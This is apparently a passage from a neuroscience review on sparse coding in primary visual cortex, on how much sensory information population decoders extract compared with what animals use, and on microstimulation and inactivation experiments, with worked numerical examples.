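The dictionary stays the same from one image to the next. The coefficients aᵢ change with the image and stand for the activity of neurons. A good description loses little of the image and needs few large coefficients, so the model looks for the lowest value of a cost that adds the two requirements together. Leaving out a scaling constant, the cost is

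E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) as penalties, with similar results. All three favour concentrating activity in a few coefficients. For example, coefficients of 5 and 0 have the same sum of squares as coefficients of 3 and 4, but a total |a| penalty of 5 instead of 7.

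Learning alternates between coefficients and dictionary. While the dictionary is fixed, the coefficients for a patch change according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/2) S′(aᵢ)

until they settle. Here bᵢ measures how well element i matches the image, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much elements i and j overlap. An active element therefore suppresses others that resemble it, while the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. Once the coefficients have settled, each element of the dictionary changes slightly:

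Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

Î is the reconstructed image, η is a small learning rate, and the angle brackets mean an average over many patches. If the reconstruction consistently lacks some feature of the patches for which element i is active, the element gradually takes on that feature. The algorithm also adjusts the overall size of each element to keep the variance of its coefficient constant. Otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty simply by making the elements bigger and the coefficients smaller.

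Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random elements on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the elements had turned into small striped patterns that together covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. On average, each element responded to a range of scales 1.1 octaves wide and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. The corresponding figures for simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and 2, so the match is good but not exact.

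Two comparisons show that the filters reflect the structure of natural images. Olshausen and Field trained the model on artificial images built from either single pixels or gratings, and it learned whichever elements the images were built from. They also applied principal components analysis to natural images. This method finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible, and the patterns it found spread across the whole patch. The patterns looked the same when the input was noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as natural images but no edges. Localised filters therefore depend on regularities that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture.

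### Three descriptions of one input

A two-pixel image shows how the cost function selects a description. The left pixel has a brightness of 3 and the right pixel 3.2. The dictionary has three elements: (1, 0) for the left pixel alone, (0, 1) for the right pixel alone, and (1, 1)/√2 for the pair. The penalty is |a| and λ is 1.

| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
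| 3 × left + 3.2 × right | 0 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| 4.24 × pair + 0.2 × right | 0 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 4.38 × pair | 0.02 | 4.38 | 4.40 |

The pair alone has the lowest total of the three, although it loses the small difference between the pixels. The algorithm would reduce the pair's coefficient further, to 3.88, giving a total of 4.15. If λ were 0.1, accuracy would matter more, and the exact description with two active elements would have a lower total than the pair alone.

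All three elements match the image to some extent, with b values of 3, 3.2 and 4.38, so all three neurons would be active if each one's activity depended only on its own match. In the model, the pair's activity cancels 2.75 of the right pixel's 3.2, and the penalty eliminates the remaining 0.45. The same happens to the left pixel, so only the pair remains active to represent the image.

This competition matters most when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the input has dimensions, like the three elements for two pixels here. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined this case as a possible strategy for V1. An overcomplete dictionary can describe the same image exactly in infinitely many ways, and only the penalty selects one of them.

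### Sparse responses to natural images

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys held their gaze still and watched movies in which a window jumped around a natural photograph, much as the eyes do when an animal looks at a scene. The window was either the same size as the neuron's receptive field or two, three or four times as wide. The researchers measured how unevenly each neuron responded over the n frames of a movie, where rᵢ is its average response to frame i:

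S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every frame and 1 if it responds to a single frame. Its average was 0.41 when the movie filled only the receptive field and 0.62 when the movie was four times as wide. The part of the movie outside the receptive field changed a neuron's response in 29% of frames, and reduced it about 4.5 times as often as it increased it. Pairs of neurons also responded less similarly when the movie was wider. We would expect these results if V1 neurons compete to represent an image, as the elements of Olshausen and Field's dictionary do.

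But Vinje and Gallant also tested 22 neurons with random sequences of gratings and found no significant difference in sparseness between these and natural movies. So high sparseness doesn't show that V1 neurons are adapted to natural scenes in particular. They may respond sparsely to any sequence in which their preferred orientation appears only occasionally.

Because Vinje and Gallant recorded neurons separately, they could not count how many were active at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, used two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects the glow of a protein that brightens when a neuron fires. They measured 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while showing each of 2,250 natural images three times. They counted a neuron as strongly active if its response exceeded half its own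 maximum. The average image strongly activated six neurons in the first monkey and four in the second, or about 0.5% of the neurons measured.

Most of these neurons responded strongly to at least one image, and many responded best to patterns more complicated than a bar. One fired most when the curved lower rim of a cat's eye fell on its receptive field. Tang and colleagues connect this specialisation to the size of V1, which has at least 200 neurons for every one that supplies it from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. With such a large dictionary, each element can be very specific. This fits the general idea of sparse coding, but it also means that the simple stripes in Olshausen and Field's dictionary describe many V1 neurons poorly.

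Tang and colleagues then trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen. It was right on 54% of trials for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28% and 21%. They describe this sparse activity as necessary and sufficient for telling the images apart. That wording is too strong, because about half of the original accuracy also remained when they removed the strongest 0.5% instead. Full accuracy required the strongest 30% to 40% of responses. The claim also applies only to the decoder, because the monkeys were just holding their gaze still.

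Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, went further and tried to reconstruct the images. They recorded from several hundred V1 neurons at a time in anaesthetised mice, using 200 natural images. About 85% of neurons responded to the images, but only 2.5% responded to any given one. Each direction of a moving grating drew responses from 12.5%, so general unresponsiveness does not explain the low figure for images. They described each image by 1,248 striped filters of different sizes, positions and orientations, predicted each filter's value from a weighted sum of neural activity, and combined the predicted values into a picture.

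The reconstructions lacked most fine detail, and their pixels had a typical correlation of about 0.33 with those of the original image. But the best reconstructions needed only about 20 neurons, and adding less responsive neurons made the reconstructions worse. Which neurons were active varied considerably between presentations of the same image, but the reconstruction stayed much the same because neurons with partly overlapping filters could substitute for one another. Removing even the most responsive neuron reduced performance by only about 5%.

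Yoshida and Ohki suggest that later areas would do best to collect activity from only the most responsive neurons, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Extra neurons can never reduce the mutual information between the population and the image, so the decline must come from how the decoder weighted them. The researchers also identified which neurons responded to an image by presenting it repeatedly. An animal that sees a scene once can't identify them this way, although a neuron with a high threshold might achieve something similar by responding only to strong inputs.

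### Why estimates of sparseness differ

Tang and colleagues' 0.5%, Yoshida and Ohki's 2.5% and Vinje and Gallant's 0.62 measure different things. Yoshida and Ohki applied the formula for S to their own data, using neurons in place of movie frames, and got only 0.36, even though 97.5% of neurons did not respond reliably to a typical image.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 neurons each have a maximum rate of 20 spikes per second, and an image drives five of them to that maximum while the others stay silent. Then 0.5% of the neurons fire above half their maximum rate, and S is 0.996. If the other 995 neurons instead fire at 2 spikes per second, the proportion above half maximum is still 0.5%, but S drops to 0.27. Whether the code counts as sparse depends on whether this weak activity matters to later areas, which neither statistic measures.

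Calcium imaging makes the choice harder because it is inaccurate at low firing rates. Tang and colleagues preferred to count the neurons responding above half of their maximum, because weak activity and drifting baselines have little effect on that count. They also chose a protein that keeps getting brighter up to 150 spikes per second. A more common protein stops brightening at 60 to 80 spikes per second, which flattens the strongest responses and makes a population look less sparse than it is. But counting responses above half of the maximum is also biased, because a neuron's maximum can only go up as researchers show it more images. A larger set of images will therefore tend to leave fewer responses above that threshold.

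Electrode recordings have the opposite sampling bias. Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, point out that traditional recordings favoured highly responsive cells, because experimenters searching for neurons find the ones that fire. They recorded many neurons at once across the layers of cat V1 and compared the whole distribution of responses with a sparse coding model. Averages can also hide wide variation between neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a continuum of sparseness among 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4.

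The absolute sparseness values also depend heavily on the length of the time window used to measure responses. Neurons often fire in a burst when the eyes land on something new, then fire less. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each simulated pause of the eyes, sparseness fell from 0.41 to 0.23 for the smallest movies and from 0.62 to 0.45 for the largest. It still increased with movie size.

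### Evidence that V1 does not maximise sparseness

Because absolute values of sparseness are hard to interpret, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, studied how sparseness changes. In their simulation, sparseness rose as a sparse coding model learned from natural images. If V1 learns in the same way, it should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. They recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, aged from 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a film. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. Activity at different electrodes also became more interdependent, whereas Barlow argued for independence.

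Their other test relied on competition between neurons. Light anaesthesia leaves most of the visual input to the cortex intact but disrupts the connections within it, which active elements in the model need to suppress their rivals. In the two-pixel example, halving the suppression would let the single-pixel elements become active alongside the pair. Anaesthesia should therefore make a sparse code denser. Instead, it made activity sparser in three rats watching a film of a walk in the woods, and deeper anaesthesia made it sparser still. Berkes and colleagues conclude that high sparseness in V1 is probably a side effect of the neurons' selectivity. A neuron that responds only to something uncommon will be silent most of the time, whatever the purpose of its selectivity.

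These results are a serious problem for the claim that V1 makes its activity as sparse as possible, but less so for Olshausen and Field's model, which balances sparseness against reconstruction error. The simulation also starts with random filters, and a newborn cortex may not. If a young ferret's neurons respond to very little, its cortex could become less sparse as it learns to describe images better. In contrast to the ferret results, *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that repeated exposure to a set of images over several days made responses sparser, mainly by weakening those that were already low or moderate.

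The anaesthesia test depends on the drug acting mainly on connections within the cortex. Berkes and colleagues checked that a flashing light still produced a clear signal relative to the background noise, but the drug also lowered firing rates, which could silence weakly driven neurons without any change in competition. *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse* (2019) lists anaesthesia and trial-to-trial variation among the possible causes of apparent sparseness. Anaesthesia can't be the whole explanation, because Yoshida and Ohki repeated their experiment in awake mice and found that only 1.5% of neurons responded to each image.

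The resemblance between the model's filters and simple cells can't show that the brain optimises sparseness, because other objectives produce similar filters. *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles* explains that independent component analysis, which seeks outputs that are as independent as possible, also produces localised, oriented filters from natural images. Olshausen and Field themselves expected several related algorithms to reach the same result. The resemblance therefore supports the whole family of theories in which V1 exploits the higher-order structure of images.

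### Efficient formats and used formats

Even a perfect match between V1 neurons and a sparse dictionary would leave open how later areas use the activity, because the cost E has no term for later areas, decisions or movements. JPEG files, for comparison, store a photograph compactly as a sum of striped patterns, but a program that counts the cars in the photograph normally converts the file back into pixels first and looks for cars in the pixels rather than the stripes.

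The two-pixel example makes the same point about behaviour. Suppose an animal has to report the total brightness of the image. A later neuron can calculate it as

total brightness = left + right + √2 × pair

where each name stands for the coefficient of that element. The calculation gives 6.2 for the dense description and 6.2 for the exact description that uses the pair. The animal would make the same report in either case, so its behaviour could not reveal which description its neurons used. The quantity that guides the report is the weighted sum, and no single element of the dictionary corresponds to it.

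Defenders of sparse coding reply that an efficient format also benefits the rest of the brain. Spikes use a lot of energy, and Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain has enough for fewer than 1% of the neurons in an area to be substantially active at once. Sparse patterns are also easier to store in memory without confusion. Two images that each activate a random 500 of 1,000 neurons will share about 250 active neurons, so learning a response to one will interfere with the other, whereas two images that each activate five will rarely share any. Olshausen and Field also argue that more independent outputs make later processing easier, which develops Barlow's point about learning associations.

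The argument from energy is probably the strongest reason to expect sparse activity, but it has no bearing on readout, because quiet neurons save energy however later areas combine their signals. The arguments from memory and readout show that a sparse format would be useful to later areas, but not that those areas use its elements one by one.

Sparse coding also has disadvantages. Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, consider the loss of generalisation especially serious. The small overlap that keeps memories apart also prevents an animal from applying what it learned about one image to a similar one. They add that silent synapses (connections that have no effect until learning activates them) and inhibitory neurons could provide the fast learning and large memory that others attribute to sparseness. They also doubt the measure of sparseness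 and the experiments that support it. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, had already given up part of his original argument. He thought he had been right to stress redundancy but had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons.

Experiments can address part of the disagreement about readout. If later areas respond to individual elements of a sparse code, activating one or a few V1 neurons should sometimes change what an animal reports. If they respond only to sums over large populations, normal fluctuations in the other neurons should usually mask such a small change.

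## Why decoders extract more information than animals use

If a decoder identifies a stimulus more accurately than the animal whose neurons it reads, the animal may not be using all the information those neurons carry. But the decoder's accuracy can be a poor guide to what a whole brain area carries, because researchers record only a fraction of its neurons. Panzeri and colleagues exclude unused information from the neural code, so under their definition it matters how much information goes unused.

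### Single neurons against a whole monkey

Monkeys judge the direction of moving dots worse than you would expect from the sensitivity of their neurons. *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) compared monkeys with individual neurons on the same task and found that most of the neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the animal.

In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) recorded from 216 neurons in the motion area MT of three macaques. The monkeys watched a screen of flickering dots for two seconds and reported which of two opposite directions the dots were moving in. Only some of the dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random. Near the limit of a monkey's ability, fewer than one dot in ten moved with the others. The researchers compared the share of dots that had to move together for the monkey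 to judge the direction with the share an observer would need if they saw only one neuron's spikes from the same trials. The two shares were usually very similar.

MT has many neurons that prefer any given direction. If their noise were independent, averaging 100 equally good neurons would multiply d′ by ten, and the monkey should be much more sensitive than any one of them. Britten and colleagues suggest that the monkey's choices depend either on a few independent neurons or on a much larger pool whose noise is correlated.

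Earlier studies had mostly found that cortical neurons were much less sensitive than the animal, though few had measured both at the same time. Two features of this experiment favoured the neurons. First, the researchers matched the size, position, speed and direction of the display to each neuron's preferences. Second, the display lasted two seconds. A monkey that decided after half a second would have used only a quarter of the spikes available to the researchers, which would halve its d′ if the noise were independent from moment to moment.

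### Noise that a decoder cannot remove

We can see how correlated noise limits a pool by averaging N identical neurons, each with sensitivity d′₁ and a noise correlation of c with every other neuron:

d′² = N d′₁² / (1 + (N − 1)c)

If d′₁ is 1 and c is 0.1, then 100 neurons give a d′ of about 3 instead of 10, and adding more neurons cannot raise it above 3.2.

Decoding studies miss this effect when they combine neurons recorded at different times, as Hung and colleagues did, because the noise in those neurons is independent. Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding*, artificially added correlations to populations built from 30 neurons in the guinea pig's inferior colliculus, a midbrain area that processes sound. When the population consisted of copies of one neuron, even weak correlations stopped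 a linear readout from improving beyond a certain point as the population grew. When the population mixed all 30 neurons, the readout kept improving in proportion to population size.

Real neurons, however, vary in how they respond to the stimulus, and four of the 30 responded in the opposite direction from the rest. A change in the stimulus therefore makes some neurons fire much more, some slightly more and a few less, which distinguishes it from noise that makes every neuron fire more. This lets a decoder cancel the shared noise by subtracting the activity of some neurons from that of others.

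Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identify the noise that no decoder can cancel. Let f′ᵢ be the change in neuron i's average response when the stimulus changes by one unit. This noise adds a covariance of ε f′ᵢ f′ⱼ between neurons i and j. On each trial, the population responds as it would to a slightly different stimulus, and ε is the variance of the difference between that stimulus and the real one. Noise in the eye could have this effect. If the retina's output for a 45-degree edge matches its usual output for a 46-degree edge, every cortical neuron that depends on it will respond as if to 46 degrees.

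The effect on the population follows from the definition of linear Fisher information, I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′, where f′ is the list of all the f′ᵢ and Σ contains the covariances of the neurons' noise. The inverse, 1/I, is the variance of the best linear estimate of the stimulus when the possible stimuli differ only slightly. Write Σ₀ for the rest of the noise and I₀ = f′ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ f′ for the information the population would carry with that noise alone. The full covariance is Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ. Multiplying it by the weights w = Σ₀⁻¹ f′, which would be best without the harmful noise, gives

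Σw = f′ + ε f′ (f′ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ f′) = (1 + εI₀) f′

Therefore Σ⁻¹ f′ = w / (1 + εI₀), and

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

The best weights are still proportional to w, so accounting for the harmful noise does not improve a decoder. The formula is equivalent to 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, which means the variances of the two kinds of error add.

Suppose the stimulus is an angle in degrees, each neuron adds 0.01 to I₀, and ε is 0.1. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the best estimate, 1/√I.

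| Neurons | I₀ | I | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.05° |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.45° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.33° |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 0.32° |

Recording 100 of these neurons would yield 91% of the information expected if their noise were independent. The ceiling would be barely detectable, and extrapolating linearly to 10,000 neurons would overestimate the information tenfold.

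Measuring the correlations between pairs of neurons would not reveal the ceiling either. In this example, the harmful noise adds only about 0.001 to each pair's correlation. With 300 trials, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative. Moreno-Bote and colleagues warn that the harmful correlations are probably very small and hidden by harmless ones. Researchers therefore check whether information levels off as they add neurons.

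Fisher information measures how well neurons distinguish nearly identical stimuli, so a ceiling on it need not limit coarser judgements. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) simulated two neurons with information-limiting correlations. Strengthening the correlations always lowered the Fisher information but increasingly raised the mutual information, which covers the whole range of stimuli.

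### Recordings from thousands of V1 neurons

In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) built a microscope with 16 laser beams to image 1,000 to 2,000 neurons at once in the V1 of awake mice. Five mice saw moving gratings tilted 30 degrees left or right of vertical. As the researchers added neurons to a linear decoder, d′² levelled off at about 1,000 neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise without changing how any one neuron responds, d′² kept rising in a straight line.

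They estimate that detecting the ceiling took between 800 and 1,500 neurons, which would explain why it was not found in earlier recordings of fewer than 350. (The same rule gives 2,000 neurons for the example in the table.) The largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as strong as any other, but it did little harm because it was almost perpendicular to the difference between the stimuli, and a much weaker pattern limited the decoder instead.

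The ceiling on d′ was close to what mice can discriminate. When another five mice were shown gratings tilted 6 degrees either way, d′ levelled off at about 2.5. This implies that mice could just distinguish gratings tilted 2.4 degrees either way, and the researchers calculate 2.3 degrees from behavioural studies of how finely mice see. They say such a close match is probably a coincidence. But if the match is even roughly right, there is little unused information to explain, and some decoders seem far better than the animal because they ignore shared noise.

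Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, found signs of a ceiling with only 273 to 386 neurons per session. If each neuron adds the same amount c to I₀, then

1/I = ε + 1/(cN)

A plot of 1/I against 1/N is then a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. Without a ceiling, ε would be zero, but it was reliably above zero in recordings from four mice watching faint moving gratings. V1 has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Kafashan and colleagues predict that tens of thousands of them carry 95% of the information about the direction of motion. Increasing the contrast of the gratings usually raised the estimated ceiling, as expected if the quality of the signal from the eye helps to set it.

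A third group, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), reached almost the opposite conclusion in *High precision coding in visual cortex*. They recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. Using V1 activity, their decoder had a threshold of 0.35 degrees for telling orientations apart and could distinguish 45 degrees from 46 on 95% of test trials. Mice that another laboratory had trained to report orientation had a threshold of 29 degrees. Fisher information varies with the inverse square of the threshold, so on these figures the mice's choices reflected about 1/7,000 of the information in V1. Neither the choice of stimuli nor the animals' level of arousal could explain the gap, and Stringer and colleagues concluded that the mice's performance is limited by how later areas decode V1.

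The size of the gap depends heavily on which behavioural threshold is used. Kafashan and colleagues cite thresholds for mice that range from 6.6 degrees to between 30 and 40 degrees, from experiments with different stimuli. Using 6.6 degrees would reduce the ratio from 83 to 19. Mice also guess and lose interest, which raises their measured thresholds for reasons unrelated to vision.

The neural estimates also differ by more than a factor of ten, since Rumyantsev and colleagues' ceiling corresponds to a difference of 4.8 degrees between gratings. In a news article from Janelia, Stringer and colleagues' institute, Marius Pachitariu suggests that the other studies recorded too few neurons. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) supports this view with a new analysis of Stringer and colleagues' data. In each of five mice,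 information grew more slowly than the number of neurons, N, but showed no sign of a ceiling. In one mouse it grew roughly as N^0.52, so ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much information.

Moosavi and colleagues also question the earlier evidence. Rumyantsev and colleagues had reduced each recording to five dimensions before decoding it. When Moosavi and colleagues applied this method to simulated neurons whose information had no ceiling, the measured information still levelled off. They add that a formula with a ceiling can fit a limited range of data very well even if no ceiling exists, which is also a problem for Kafashan and colleagues' extrapolation.

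V1 can't carry more information about the image than the retina supplies, so there must be some limit. Moosavi and colleagues accept this and leave the retina's limit out of their theory. Their "unbounded" growth therefore means only that shared noise had not limited the pattern they observed, and projecting that pattern to much larger populations is also an extrapolation. Stringer and colleagues' threshold is harder to dismiss, because a decoder that succeeds on test trials can only underestimate the information present. With their stimuli, mouse V1 almost certainly carries much finer information about orientation than mice have shown in behavioural tests. The limit could still be lower for faint or moving gratings.

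### A readout that serves many tasks

A mouse has little reason to distinguish 45 degrees from 46, so a readout that discards this information may be good enough for the animal. Stringer and colleagues suggest that the mouse could still use fine differences in orientation as the first step in another computation, whose result it cannot report.

The best readout for one task can also be a poor one for another. Kafashan and colleagues found that about 30% of the neurons in a recording could supply 90% of its information for telling one pair of directions apart, but the same neurons supplied only about 55% for a neighbouring pair. Losing 45% of the information raises the threshold by only about a third, so relying on the wrong neurons would explain very little of an 83-fold gap. A readout that also kept the same weights for both pairs could lose far more.

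*A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals use one set of weights for whatever stimuli they meet. The proposal is meant to explain why animals tend to perform better when the average noise correlation in visual cortex falls, for example when they pay attention. A decoder designed for a single discrimination should hardly benefit from this drop, because it can avoid most of the shared noise. But a general readout has to respond to all the features the neurons are tuned to, and shared noise is strongest along those same dimensions, so the readout can't avoid it.

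To test the idea, Ni and colleagues recorded from V4 in two monkeys. Two striped patches flashed on and off until one changed orientation by one of five amounts, and the monkey had to look towards the change. A cue told the monkey which patch was more likely to change. They trained one decoder to detect the middle-sized change as accurately as possible, and another to predict from the same neurons whether the monkey would respond. They compared these with decoders of a simulated visual cortex, including one whose weights had to work for every orientation. Decoders built for a broad range of orientations matched the monkeys' strategy better than those built for a narrow range, and their performance depended more on the amount of shared noise.

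The result supports a general readout only for orientation, because the stimuli did not vary in colour, shape or movement. The ideal general decoder could be built only in the simulation, because the recordings included just five orientation changes, which were too few. The task also rewarded the monkeys for detecting any change, which favours a broad readout. A monkey trained for months on one fine discrimination might read out the same neurons differently.

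### Choice correlations and efficient readout

The most direct test of efficiency would compare an animal's performance with that of the best decoder of all the relevant neurons, but nobody can record them all. In 2015 Xaq Pitkow and colleagues introduced a test that works with one neuron at a time. It uses the choice correlation, which is the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus when the stimulus is held fixed. This measure is closely related to choice probability and easier to work with mathematically.

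Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, set out the derivation. If the animal's estimate is a weighted sum w·r, its covariance with neuron k is the kth entry of Σw. The best possible weights make Σw proportional to f′, as in the derivation of the ceiling. Each neuron's choice correlation is then proportional to f′ₖ/σₖ, its own sensitivity to the stimulus, where σₖ is the standard deviation of its noise. With the constant worked out, the prediction is

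choice correlation of neuron k = d′ of neuron k / d′ of the animal

For example, a neuron with a d′ of 0.5 in an animal with a d′ of 2 should have a choice correlation of 0.25, or a choice probability of about 0.61. This prediction holds for any structure of noise correlations, as long as they do not change with the stimulus. A neuron more sensitive than the animal would need a choice correlation above 1, which is impossible. If Newsome and colleagues' comparison was fair to the monkeys, the most sensitive neurons in that study are evidence that the monkeys did not use all the available information.

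If an animal made the best use of 10,000 equally sensitive neurons with independent noise, each would have a choice correlation of 0.01 and a choice probability below 0.51. Measured values are often larger. A choice probability of 0.55 corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11, as if the animal were using only about 80 independent neurons. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Either shared noise limits the information, so that every neuron's fluctuations partly reflect the animal's error, or the animal reads only the noisiest patterns of activity and discards nearly all the available information.

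*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, by Yang and colleagues, extends the test to information that a linear readout misses. If bright and dark edges are equally common, a neuron that fires more for bright vertical edges and less for dark ones may have the same average response to every orientation. Its d′ and its choice correlation are then both zero, so the linear test has nothing to compare. But its responses vary more from trial to trial when the edge is vertical. Yang and colleagues apply the test to nonlinear combinations of the recorded activity, such as the square of one neuron's response or the product of two. If the brain makes the best use of this information, how well each combination predicts the choice should be proportional to how much it reveals about the stimulus.

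They applied this to V1 recordings from macaques that had to judge which distribution an oriented stimulus came from, and the results were consistent with near-optimal nonlinear decoding. They also report that earlier recordings from the vestibular system, which senses balance and movement, fitted the linear prediction. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that brains generally waste most of their sensory information. But the test assumes that signals run only from the senses to the decision. Feedback could also produce a pattern that fits the prediction, and the fit would then not be evidence of efficient readout.

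Noise that enters after an efficient readout reduces every neuron's choice correlation to the same fraction of its predicted value. That fraction is the proportion of the variance in the final decision that comes from the recorded population. If three-quarters of the variance arises later, every choice correlation will be a quarter of the predicted size. A badly weighted readout would usually change the choice correlations of different neurons by different factors.

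### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The rival explanations make different predictions for an experiment that records thousands of neurons while the animal makes fine discriminations.

| Explanation | Decoder's accuracy as neurons are added | The animal's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Information levels off early | Stops near the animal's accuracy | Tend to fall on the same trials as the decoder's |
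| Poorly weighted readout | Rises well above the animal's | Follow a different weighted sum of the same neurons |
| General-purpose readout | Rises well above the animal's | Follow the weighted sum that works best across many stimuli |
| Noise added after the readout | Rises well above the animal's | Mostly unrelated to the neurons' fluctuations |

Stringer and colleagues found that the variability of V1 neurons could not account for the variability in mice's behaviour during a discrimination task. Activity related to behaviour arose across a network of areas outside the sensory system. This is evidence against both an early limit in V1 and a readout that simply weights V1 badly, since such a readout would let V1 noise affect the choices. The information seems to be lost later, at least in that task.

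Most of the other evidence comes from studies that did not measure a population of neurons and behaviour together. Rumyantsev and colleagues and Kafashan and colleagues recorded from mice that were only watching, and took their behavioural figures from other studies. Newsome and colleagues measured the monkey and the neuron on the same trials, but recorded only one neuron at a time. An experiment that recorded many neurons while the animal performed the task would also have to establish how long the animal collects evidence. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, show how to estimate this period, and the number of neurons the animal uses, from joint measurements of neural activity and behaviour, although they demonstrate the method on artificial data.

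Experimenters would need more than one task to tell whether an animal's readout is general-purpose or just poor. If the same weights predicted the animal's choices about orientation, contrast and size, but were suboptimal for each, that would favour a general-purpose readout. Long training on a single discrimination could then show whether the weights can specialise.

Recordings alone may be consistent with very different readouts. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed the mismatch between choice signals and the effects of silencing in MSTd and VIP. Even together, the two kinds of data fitted two opposite accounts, that the monkeys gave VIP too much weight or that they gave it too little. Which account is right depends on the structure of the shared noise, which is extremely difficult to measure. They propose measuring choice correlations while inactivating one of the areas, because the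 two accounts then predict different results.

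## What silencing and stimulating neurons can show

If the brain uses the information in a population of neurons, changing their activity should change what the animal does. Researchers can temporarily silence neurons (inactivation) or use an electric current or light to make them fire. Inactivation should show that the animal doesn't rely on an area like the one in Pohl and colleagues' spillover example, since it would choose just as well without it. But the results can be hard to interpret. When two laboratories silenced the same area of the monkey brain, one found no effect on perceptual decisions and the other found a large effect that soon disappeared.

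### Stimulating the motion area

The motion area MT suits these experiments because more than 90% of its neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) used a toxin to destroy a few square millimetres of MT in monkeys. The monkeys then needed three to eight times as many dots to move together before they could judge the direction, but only on the side of the visual field opposite the damage. They could still judge the orientation of a faint grating there as well as before. Motion judgements therefore depend on MT, but MT might only keep another area active enough to compute the direction. Its activity would then be permissive, in Panzeri and colleagues' terms, and not instructive.

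An experiment led by Daniel Salzman addressed this by adding activity. The researchers placed an electrode among MT neurons that preferred the same direction and, on half the trials, passed a weak current through it while the monkey watched the dots. If MT only kept other areas active, the extra firing should not favour either answer. If later areas use MT's activity to judge direction, the extra firing should push the monkey's choices towards the direction those neurons prefer. The current had a reliable effect at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those it pushed choices towards the preferred direction. If the direction of each push were random, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 35 million experiments. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 20% of the dots move in the preferred direction.

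The eye movement that reported the preferred direction varied from site to site, so the current was probably not just triggering eye movements. The current also seems to have stayed fairly local, since it pushed choices in opposite directions at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart where neurons preferred opposite directions. But Newsome and colleagues do not conclude that all motion perception depends on MT, because they had chosen a display and a task that suited MT neurons as well as possible.

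### Stimulating a few neurons

Salzman's electrode excited an unknown number of neurons, whereas Houweling and Brecht (2008) stimulated one at a time. They first trained rats to report weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and then made a single neuron there fire. The rats responded slightly more often than without stimulation, and on average the extra spikes prompted a response on about 5% of trials. Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) used light to activate chosen neurons in the same area in mice. Although this made neighbouring neurons less active, the mice noticed the stimulation once about 14 neurons were activated, and their performance levelled off at about 37.

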